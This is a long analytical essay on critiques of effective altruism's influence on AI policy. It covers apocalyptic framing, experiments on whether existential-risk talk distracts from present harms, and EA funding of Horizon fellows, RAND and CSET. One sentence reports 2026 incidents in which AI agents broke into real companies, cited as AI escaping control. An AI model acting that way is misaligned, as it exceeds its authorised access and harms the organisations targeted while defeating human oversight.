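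Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in December 2021 and called it the most emotionally draining paper she and Kemp had ever written. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She wrote that senior scholars had told them in private that people could lose their funding from effective altruists if central figures were criticised, and that some had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She and Kemp didn't know whether that fear was justified. She thanked others for their careful and respectful criticism.

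The public response was much friendlier. MacAskill wrote that it pained him to hear this and that he would be excited to fund critical work. A reader who recommends grants said that well-argued criticism of the movement would count strongly in an applicant's favour, and that the paper had made them less inclined to see technological development as inevitable. These replies are encouraging, but they can't show how critics will fare when they later apply for money. People who had been afraid to criticise the movement had little reason to say so in public.

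One objection on the Forum was that views that give little weight to the future are also undemocratic, because they put people alive today far ahead of everyone who comes later. Future people do lack a vote, but they also have no way to dismiss someone who claims to speak for them, so anyone who makes that claim should have to persuade today's voters.

More participation might not change the agenda as much as critics hope. Elected legislators passed SB 53, which addresses weapons and loss of control, and the governor who signed it had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. They didn't need to accept total utilitarianism to legislate about these risks.

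### Foresight at the World Health Organization

Institutions outside effective altruism also use imagined futures to shape policy. In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) examined the eight foresight reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) published between 2021 and 2024. He counted 34 "weak" narratives, which concern particular uses of AI such as discovering antibiotics, and three "strong" ones, in which AI is superhuman, threatens humanity's existence or transforms everything. The strong narratives all appeared in opening sections, where they helped to justify the foresight exercise, and two of the three were the same passage. None of the reports raised the possibility of superintelligence.

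The WHO's method accounts for some of this. It excluded uses of AI that seemed unlikely or unimportant, and the experts expected most of the rest within five to ten years. A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance would probably be excluded too. Longtermists give much more weight to how bad an outcome would be, so they would keep the catastrophe and might exclude a probable but modest improvement in hospital software.

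Tucker argues that the WHO used these exercises to defend its authority over global health when technology companies were challenging it. The WHO controlled the choice of experts, the method and the framing, and the experts made the results look legitimate. Gleiberman makes a very similar argument about effective altruists, although the WHO's picture of AI was almost the opposite of theirs. If institutions generally tend to imagine futures that suit them, finding this tendency among effective altruists is not evidence of transhumanism in particular.

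Tucker has weaker evidence about the WHO's motives than about its reports. He classified the passages by himself, although he discussed the work with colleagues, and he couldn't see which ideas the WHO had rejected. Health officials may write about diagnosis and drug discovery simply because it is part of their job.

### Rules for events that have not happened

An objection to all anticipatory rules is also an objection to vaccination, nuclear safety rules and climate policy. American nuclear power stations had containment buildings long before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building.

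Nordmann can accept these policies, as he accepts action on global warming, because they extend what people already know. Physicists, for example, understood how reactor fuel could melt. But the line between the known world and a new one is less sharp than he suggests. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action flagship report* warns that the risks from extreme weather have "moved well beyond what history can tell us". Disaster planners therefore have to prepare for some events without a precedent, as do AI regulators, who have far less theory to help them.

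An American vaccination campaign in 1976 is an example of anticipation that went wrong. After a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic. About 45 million people had the injection. The pandemic never came, but doctors noticed roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. Officials stopped the campaign in December, after ten weeks.

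They could correct the mistake because doctors were watching for harm from the precaution as well as from flu. Nordmann recommends this kind of vigilance about what decisions actually do. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving their models, but nobody has to report harm that the rules themselves may cause, such as when a company decides not to build a useful medical model. The largest developers also write their own plans and choose their own thresholds, and the law doesn't require an outside audit of the results. An anticipatory rule is more accountable when somebody independent takes the measurements, companies and critics can challenge the threshold, and legislators have to review the rule after a fixed time.

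Examining the people who make the forecasts also helps. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, defends "critical-hermeneutic" exercises, which treat an imagined future as something to interpret and question. In such an exercise on SB 53, people could ask why legislators counted deaths and dollars but not lost jobs, and why they set the thresholds so high that only a few rich companies have to publish a plan.

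It also matters how a scenario came to seem urgent. Anderson describes an exercise in which people acted out a biological attack on the United States. Congress later heard testimony about their surprise and horror at how unprepared the country was, which helped bring about more work on preparedness. The exercise gave participants a vivid idea of what an attack would be like, but no evidence of how likely one was.

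## Apocalyptic language and public attention to AI's present harms

Effective altruists' talk about the future, which Gleiberman calls apocalyptic, can create a sense of urgency, much as the mock biological attack did. She also says that worrying about imagined future AI gives technology investors "a convenient distraction" from the problems AI causes now.

### The precipice and the most important century

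Talk about the future is apocalyptic when it presents today as a turning point between salvation and final ruin. Usually the speakers also believe that they can see what is coming and most other people can't. (The Greek word *apokalypsis* means an unveiling.)

Gleiberman finds this pattern in effective altruists' own phrases. Ord called his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Karnofsky wrote in 2021 about "the most important century", and others in the movement speak of a "hinge of history". She takes these phrases to mean that what people do today will decide whether humanity settles space or declines and dies out.

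The claim that this is "the most important century" needs good evidence. If humanity lasts a million years in all, like a typical mammal species, it will live through about 10,000 centuries, and a century picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being the most important. Some evidence does favour this one, since nobody could destroy civilisation in an afternoon before nuclear weapons, and nobody before us had machines that could do scientific research. But the next few centuries may be dangerous for the same reasons, so it is much easier to defend the claim that this century is unusually important than the claim that it is the most important.

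Gleiberman also objects that this kind of language leaves people only two options, such as good AI or bad AI. The criticism is fair to the slogans but less fair to longer pieces, such as those by Dickens and Forethought, which consider futures between the two extremes.

### Religious patterns in AI

Gleiberman draws on *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, for the comparison with religion. Geraci identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. He finds all three in popular science books about AI, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die. They predict that people will copy their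 minds into machines, live forever in a virtual world, and even "resurrect" the dead as simulations.

These ideas also reached governments. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how the US Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, which became law in 2003. Congress doubled its spending on the field, which Geraci credits to Kurzweil and other advocates. He also cites a 2007 report in which a congressional committee discussed the singularity. This partly supports Gleiberman's view that apocalyptic ideas can attract public money. However, Kurzweil made promises rather than warnings, and Congress might well have funded nanotechnology just to get new industries.

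Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil better than it fits Ord or Yudkowsky. In the ancient texts God has already fixed the ending, and Kurzweil likewise thinks that progress is inevitable. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, upheaval in these stories about AI is a necessary step towards the new Eden. Ord and Yudkowsky fear that the upheaval could be the end of everything and want to prevent it. A closer biblical parallel for their warnings is Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They changed their ways and it survived. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because people who survive may have heeded the warning or may never have been in danger.

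Torres goes further than Geraci and calls the TESCREAL ideologies a new secular religion whose followers want to build heaven in this world. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make a community a religion.

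Resembling a religion doesn't make a forecast false, and the way to check a forecast is to look at the evidence. Geraci leaves the accuracy of the predictions aside and studies their influence. One of his examples is a special report on the singularity that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in 2008. Most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. AI now proves theorems and completes software projects that would take a skilled person days, so centuries looks like a poor estimate, but nobody has copied a mind into a machine. The religious tone of Kurzweil's books would not have helped a reader in 2008 guess which prediction would do better.

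The resemblance does make a forecast's popularity weak evidence for it, because people who grew up with stories of judgement and salvation may find a similar story about machines convincing for that reason alone. Geraci contrasts the United States with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas help people see robots as partners, without any expectation of an apocalypse. The performance of actual AI systems is much better evidence of whether a singularity is coming.

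### Crisis as a licence for power

Gleiberman also takes the idea of "crisis epistemology" from the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who argues in *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020) that colonisers often defend their actions as a response to a crisis. They assume that the crisis is unprecedented, so the past offers few lessons, and urgent, so justice will have to wait. In the 1950s, for example, a new dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. American politicians justified such sacrifices by citing the needs of the Cold War, and one senator publicly thanked "our Indian friends" for giving up their way of life.

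Whyte accepts that a crisis can be real, as in the main example, climate change. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and Uganda's wildlife authority set up a tree plantation on Mount Elgon to offset emissions from Dutch power companies. The authority violently drove the residents off the land, and according to a report Whyte quotes, park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The plantation was meant to address a real danger, but the people who suffered for it had no say in it.

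Whyte doesn't discuss AI, but the argument suggests a useful way to judge any precaution against it, by asking who bears the burden and whether they had a say. California's SB 53 does well on this test because its duties fall on AI developers, and the heaviest fall on the richest of them. The mass surveillance that Bostrom has considered and the air strikes on data centres that Yudkowsky has proposed do very badly. Gleiberman accuses transhumanists in general of using the threat of ruin to impose their will on the world, but she gives no example comparable to Celilo Falls. Her closest is the claim that they dismiss researchers who study the harms AI does today.

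### Three experiments on 10,800 people

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. "Attention" can mean what individuals worry about, what newspapers cover, what legislators discuss or what funders pay for. The hypothesis could be true of only some of these.

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments from 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

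The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Some participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms, and others read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

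The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
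| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. In most comparisons, they also slightly raised concern about immediate harm or made no clear difference to it. The exception, Study 2, fits the distraction hypothesis, since people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale.

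Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the Study 2 result had a P-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is a poor reason to ignore the result. A better reason to doubt it is that the effect disappeared in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The experiments make a large distraction effect on individuals unlikely, but the article's title is stronger than its results justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

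Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as roughly equal, which would be surprising if they were imagining human extinction.

These experiments measure individual concern just after people have read some headlines. They do not test effects on media and political agendas, budgets or legislation. Participants could give both kinds of danger a high rating, but an editor with room for only one story has to choose between them, as does a committee with time for only one topic.

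When the results came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said he had been wrong about the distraction hypothesis and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He now thought it had failed for political campaigns as well as for individual opinions, because AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

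### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn the complaint into a formal argument to test it. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, has a professional interest in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in training large models. Most of his co-authors are academic philosophers, and anyone can check their reasoning.

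In their version, the argument starts by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported.

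They agree that investment rose, and funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They are probably right about those years, but Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had accelerated AGI suggests that they dismiss the effect of such talk too quickly for earlier ones. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on current harms, although they don't show that it did.

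On the influence of executives, Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and many others signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in 2023, and that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. If AI executives are influential because they are rich, they would be influential whatever the topic. But AI executives can present themselves to legislators as something like trusted guides to the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives could never have done with smoking. Swoboda and colleagues don't really answer this part of the complaint.

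They doubt that companies steer the discussion towards the future, and give two examples. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because it made biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and whistleblowers complained that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop its employees warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about the dangers of AI would be unlikely to stop such warnings, but it might if it wanted to choose which dangers people talked about. Two examples are too few to show how companies usually behave.

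Their evidence about politicians quickly became outdated. They cite President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and the decision of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign bills on deepfakes and veto one on catastrophic risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, that September. Two weeks later, however, he signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. So California's legislators addressed both catastrophic risk and an existing harm in the same year.

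Against the other premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't always fixed, because worry about one danger of a technology can make people curious about its other dangers. They admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose between the two.

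Their reconstruction also makes the critics' case harder to prove than necessary, because it combines four effects when any one of them might cause some distraction. The simplest version of the case doesn't depend on any of the four. It assumes only that officials have limited time, as Nordmann and Rip complained about ethicists. Testing that version requires data on how people spend their time and money.

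### Searches, grants and laws

Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on Grunewald for this kind of data. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked in 2023 at what happened after extinction risk became big news that spring, and admits to being closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on current harms.

One source was Google searches. In Grunewald's statistical model, when interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model makes the big assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald calls the evidence weak.

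Grants are more informative because they are real money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on current harms. Funding was rising for the campaigners who had most reason to fear losing it, although some of these decisions may predate the change in mood, since foundations can take months to approve a grant.

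The best example on the other side is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the first big international meeting of its kind. Three of its four discussions of risk were about topics related to existential risk, and only one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were already dealing with harms like bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find the choice reasonable, and compare it to climate summits that concentrate on global warming instead of local air pollution. Even if they are right, existential risk still took up most of the agenda.

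AI's present harms have recently received plenty of attention in American politics. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Three and a half years of prominent warnings about extinction had not kept these subjects out of the election. Candidates might have discussed them even more without the warnings, but there is no way to test this.

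Grunewald eventually decided that the distraction debate was unimportant, because it depends on a disagreement about the size of the risks. Discussing extinction isn't a distraction if AI has a few per cent chance of killing everyone, but even one hearing on it is a waste of time if the chance is negligible. This explains why the two sides talk past each other, but it doesn't settle how to divide public attention. People who agreed on the size of both risks could still think that a tenth hearing on extinction would be less useful than a first hearing on automated hiring.

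### What gets people to act

Some campaigners who fear extinction doubt that talking about it helps their cause. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI might wipe out humanity and want it regulated more strongly. They argue that warnings about extinction rarely lead the public to act, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover.

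An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes covering jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was among the bottom two themes for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

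The method forces respondents to choose between messages, which is useful because people often rate everything highly. It measures how persuasive the messages are relative to each other, not in absolute terms, so even the top message might persuade few people. Respondents also didn't have to act on any message, such as by signing a petition or calling a politician. Three messages per theme is a small sample, so the wording of one can affect the score for the whole theme. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health score, and better-written messages might have raised the score for extinction.

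Search data point the same way as the test. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If so, warnings about extinction can hardly have monopolised the public's attention. They may still have monopolised the attention of officials, who are freer to set their own agenda when voters aren't interested.

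Polls from 2026 show that the American public is worried about AI, including about human survival. In a September Quinnipiac poll, discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

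These polls don't contradict the message test. Somebody can be concerned about extinction when a pollster asks and still be more likely to write to a senator about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite earlier polls in which about 60 per cent of people worried about losing control of AI. The test is more than a year old and predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies. Those incidents gave people a concrete example of AI escaping control, which Trippenbach and colleagues said the public lacked. Someone would have to repeat the test to learn whether the incidents changed the ranking.

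Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This almost reverses the distraction hypothesis, because attention to present harms would support efforts to prevent extinction. Gleiberman might recognise the method, since the public would again hear about the more familiar cause first. But Trippenbach and colleagues also treat the harms to workers and children as real, and they published their plan openly.

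### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, refuses to choose between present and future risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say the organisation takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously but objects to AGI becoming the only focus. They criticise pessimists as well as optimists, such as those who expect AI to deliver fusion power and so solve the environmental problems it causes.

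These critics accept that work on present and future risks could, in theory, support each other. They think this fails in practice because longtermists multiply even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by an almost infinite number of future people. The result outweighs any benefit to people alive today, such as a new hospital. A person who believes that some rights must never be traded away cannot enter that belief in the calculation as a number, so the method favours one kind of ethics even though it looks neutral.

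This is a strong objection to the version of longtermism in which future people outweigh everything else. It is much weaker against someone who fears that AI will kill people alive now. For that person, a 1 per cent chance means 80 million expected deaths, which is enormous but can still be compared with deaths from malaria. Müller and Spielkamp also say that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their core method. Yet effective altruists spend about half their money on global health, so many of them evidently don't let future people outweigh everything else.

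Müller and Spielkamp also argue that existential risk is a convenient subject for companies, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. This argument leaves out what governments might do in the meantime. For example, a legal limit on the size of training runs would cost the companies a great deal of money.

They offer a little evidence on how companies divide their resources, which the surveys can't show. At the end of August 2025, they looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. They considered the jobs testing whether AI could help with weapons justified, but otherwise thought the companies were putting substantial resources into more speculative scenarios and advertising fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society. They call this a qualitative inspection, and advertisements don't show how many people already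 do each kind of work. Counting existing staff would test the distraction hypothesis much better.

Their most constructive argument is that present harms can lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations may weaken democracy, weakened democracies may fail to cooperate, and governments that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with a threat to human survival. They think longtermists may neglect this route because it has many steps and is hard to model, though they say showing this would take more research. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to oppose discriminatory software today.

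AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing how an AI system would affect people's fundamental rights. A developer could assess a new model this way in the same month that it tests whether the model can help build a weapon, but the two jobs need different experts and both need funding.

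## Funding, staffing and influence on AI research and policy

Effective altruists have spent far more on tests of catastrophic dangers than on assessments of fundamental rights. Gleiberman argues that their money influences what scientists study and what governments worry about, and that both end up serving the technology. For that to happen, the money has to reach people who can affect research or policy, such as researchers choosing topics, students choosing careers, aides drafting bills or candidates running for office.

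### How a small field grew

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. By 2024 philanthropists were giving $110 million to $130 million a year, and by 2025 about 1,100 people worked in the field full time, 600 of them on technical research. These later figures are rough because they come from Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*, which compiles other people's estimates. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page listed more than 320 grants by May 2025, totaling over $450 million. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was about a fifteenth of that total.

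Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, often met effective altruists at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley, when they were a close-knit group outside the mainstream. When the FTX Future Fund began giving away Sam Bankman-Fried's money in 2022, she and four colleagues at Princeton used its grants as a starting point to study how such a group sustains itself and spreads its ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) call the group an "epistemic community", whose members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

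They found that these activities reinforce one another. In their imagined example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Nobody has told her to do any of this. People like her spread through companies, universities and policy organisations and keep contributing to the debate about AI. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed adds that the community has its own polling organisations, which ask the public whether AI will kill everyone and pass the results to journalists and officials.

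Grants can also reach researchers who have no interest in the community. Ahmed told Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research instead. They saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. The effect of such a grant depends on what the professor would otherwise have studied. It changes little if she was already studying why image recognition fails and only relabelled her work "safety", but it moves a scientist to a different subject if she gave up work on medical scans.

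Ahmed and her colleagues explain well how a community reproduces itself, but they can't show that this one is unusual, because they chose not to examine others in depth. Most academic fields also give students a reading list and help them find jobs. Their own paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*, alongside Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. One of the issue's editors told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Unlike most fields, though, AI safety relies heavily on one donor couple, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

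Money doesn't explain all of the community's growth. Ahmed remembers asking her co-authors in 2022 why their study would still matter if the community had dissolved a year later. The community lost one of its richest donors when FTX went bankrupt that November, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, and Ahmed describes its release as the main reason sceptics on the fringes of the community became worried. More recently, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. The article's author thinks researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths.

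### The Horizon fellows

The best-known attempt to bring such people into government is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains experts in AI and biotechnology and pays them to work in Washington for a year or two. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then working out how Congress should regulate AI, and his three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. Critics told Politico that the fellows might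 draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered these criticisms in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for the first class, but he said he had run it independently. He also said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. The office and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. His examples of this work included checking AI tools for fairness and helping to run a free Covid testing programme. He added that some people who had worked for the big AI companies became quite critical of them.

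Most fellows received a base salary of $105,000, far below what an AI engineer can earn in industry, so the pay is unlikely to attract people who only want money. The fellows' convictions could still bias the programme without instructions from the donor. Someone who gives up a large salary to work on AI policy probably thinks AI is very important, and many such people think this because they fear it. An effective altruist site lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks", so some effective altruists evidently see it as a way to work on those risks.

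The fellows' views varied. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that some published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Two had worked on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group the Project on Government Oversight, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. His objection holds even if every fellow is honest, because voters don't know who pays their senator's aides.

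The programme has grown since then. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By Horizon's own count, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, its programmes had helped more than 150 people into technology policy by the end of 2025. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. A funder seeking lasting influence may care more about this retention than about anything a fellow does in the first year.

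Funders outside effective altruism have also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid people who worked in the White House science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies.

In May 2024, Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI that called for at least $32 billion a year in public money for non-military AI. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation, though it also had a section on safeguarding against risks. The plan seems a strong example for Gleiberman, because three of the four senators had fellows whose funder worried about catastrophe, yet the plan called for much more AI.

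The $32 billion figure came from a national commission's 2021 report, before the fellowship existed. Schmidt chaired the commission, its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and its main argument was the need to compete with China. One member, Jason Matheny, does link the commission to effective altruism. Congress never provided close to $32 billion or passed Blumenthal's licensing proposal, so it is hard to see much effect from the fellows on either spending or licensing.

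### RAND and the executive order

Matheny, who had earlier applied a health economist's methods to the study of extinction, became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022. RAND is a large think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he chose a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers needed. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that October on the same terms, according to its page *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October.

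That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the main findings in a hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), including that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress about six weeks earlier.

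RAND said it contributed initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. It later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who runs a research centre at RAND, complained that Politico's tone was conspiratorial. He said that advising policymakers is "literally what we do". He also pointed out that the order's rules on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) did not come from his centre's report on the subject, because AI companies had promised the White House such protection months before the report.

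RAND was involved. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. How much difference RAND made is less clear. The companies' promises show that some of these ideas were already circulating in July, and six matching recommendations could mean that RAND persuaded the White House or that both had been listening to the same people.

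The money and the influence are also hard to separate because Matheny already had the access before Open Philanthropy's April gift, but Open Philanthropy had helped him earlier in his career. It explained the gift partly by saying it was impressed by his earlier work, including in the White House, where he and Alstott had both served under Biden. It had also been almost the only funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank he founded in 2019.

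President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered both present harms and the long-term risks that critics had feared would draw attention away from them. Its opening section warned that careless use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and displace workers. It had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and told agencies to look at tenant screening, hiring and criminal justice. Section 4 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that California later adopted.

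Cruz disliked the order largely because it addressed present harms. He thought officials would use misinformation and bias as excuses to censor conservatives, and he mocked the safety standards as "woke". He also argued, as many critics on the left do, that the order protected established companies from competition. In his letter, he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic, but in 2025 he moved that stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

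Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND after the controversy. Its grants included $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $2.5 million in May 2025. Good Ventures lists the May 2025 grant as going to several projects, including a new centre for the study of China.

### Chips for China

CSET, which Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021, probably had its largest effect on chip policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the government first imposed in October 2022.

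Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, and the government reimbursed Georgetown every month. The usual complaint that a private donor pays such staff therefore doesn't fit his case, because the donor had funded the think tank where he made his name but not his White House work. Buchanan said he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The Washington Examiner itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

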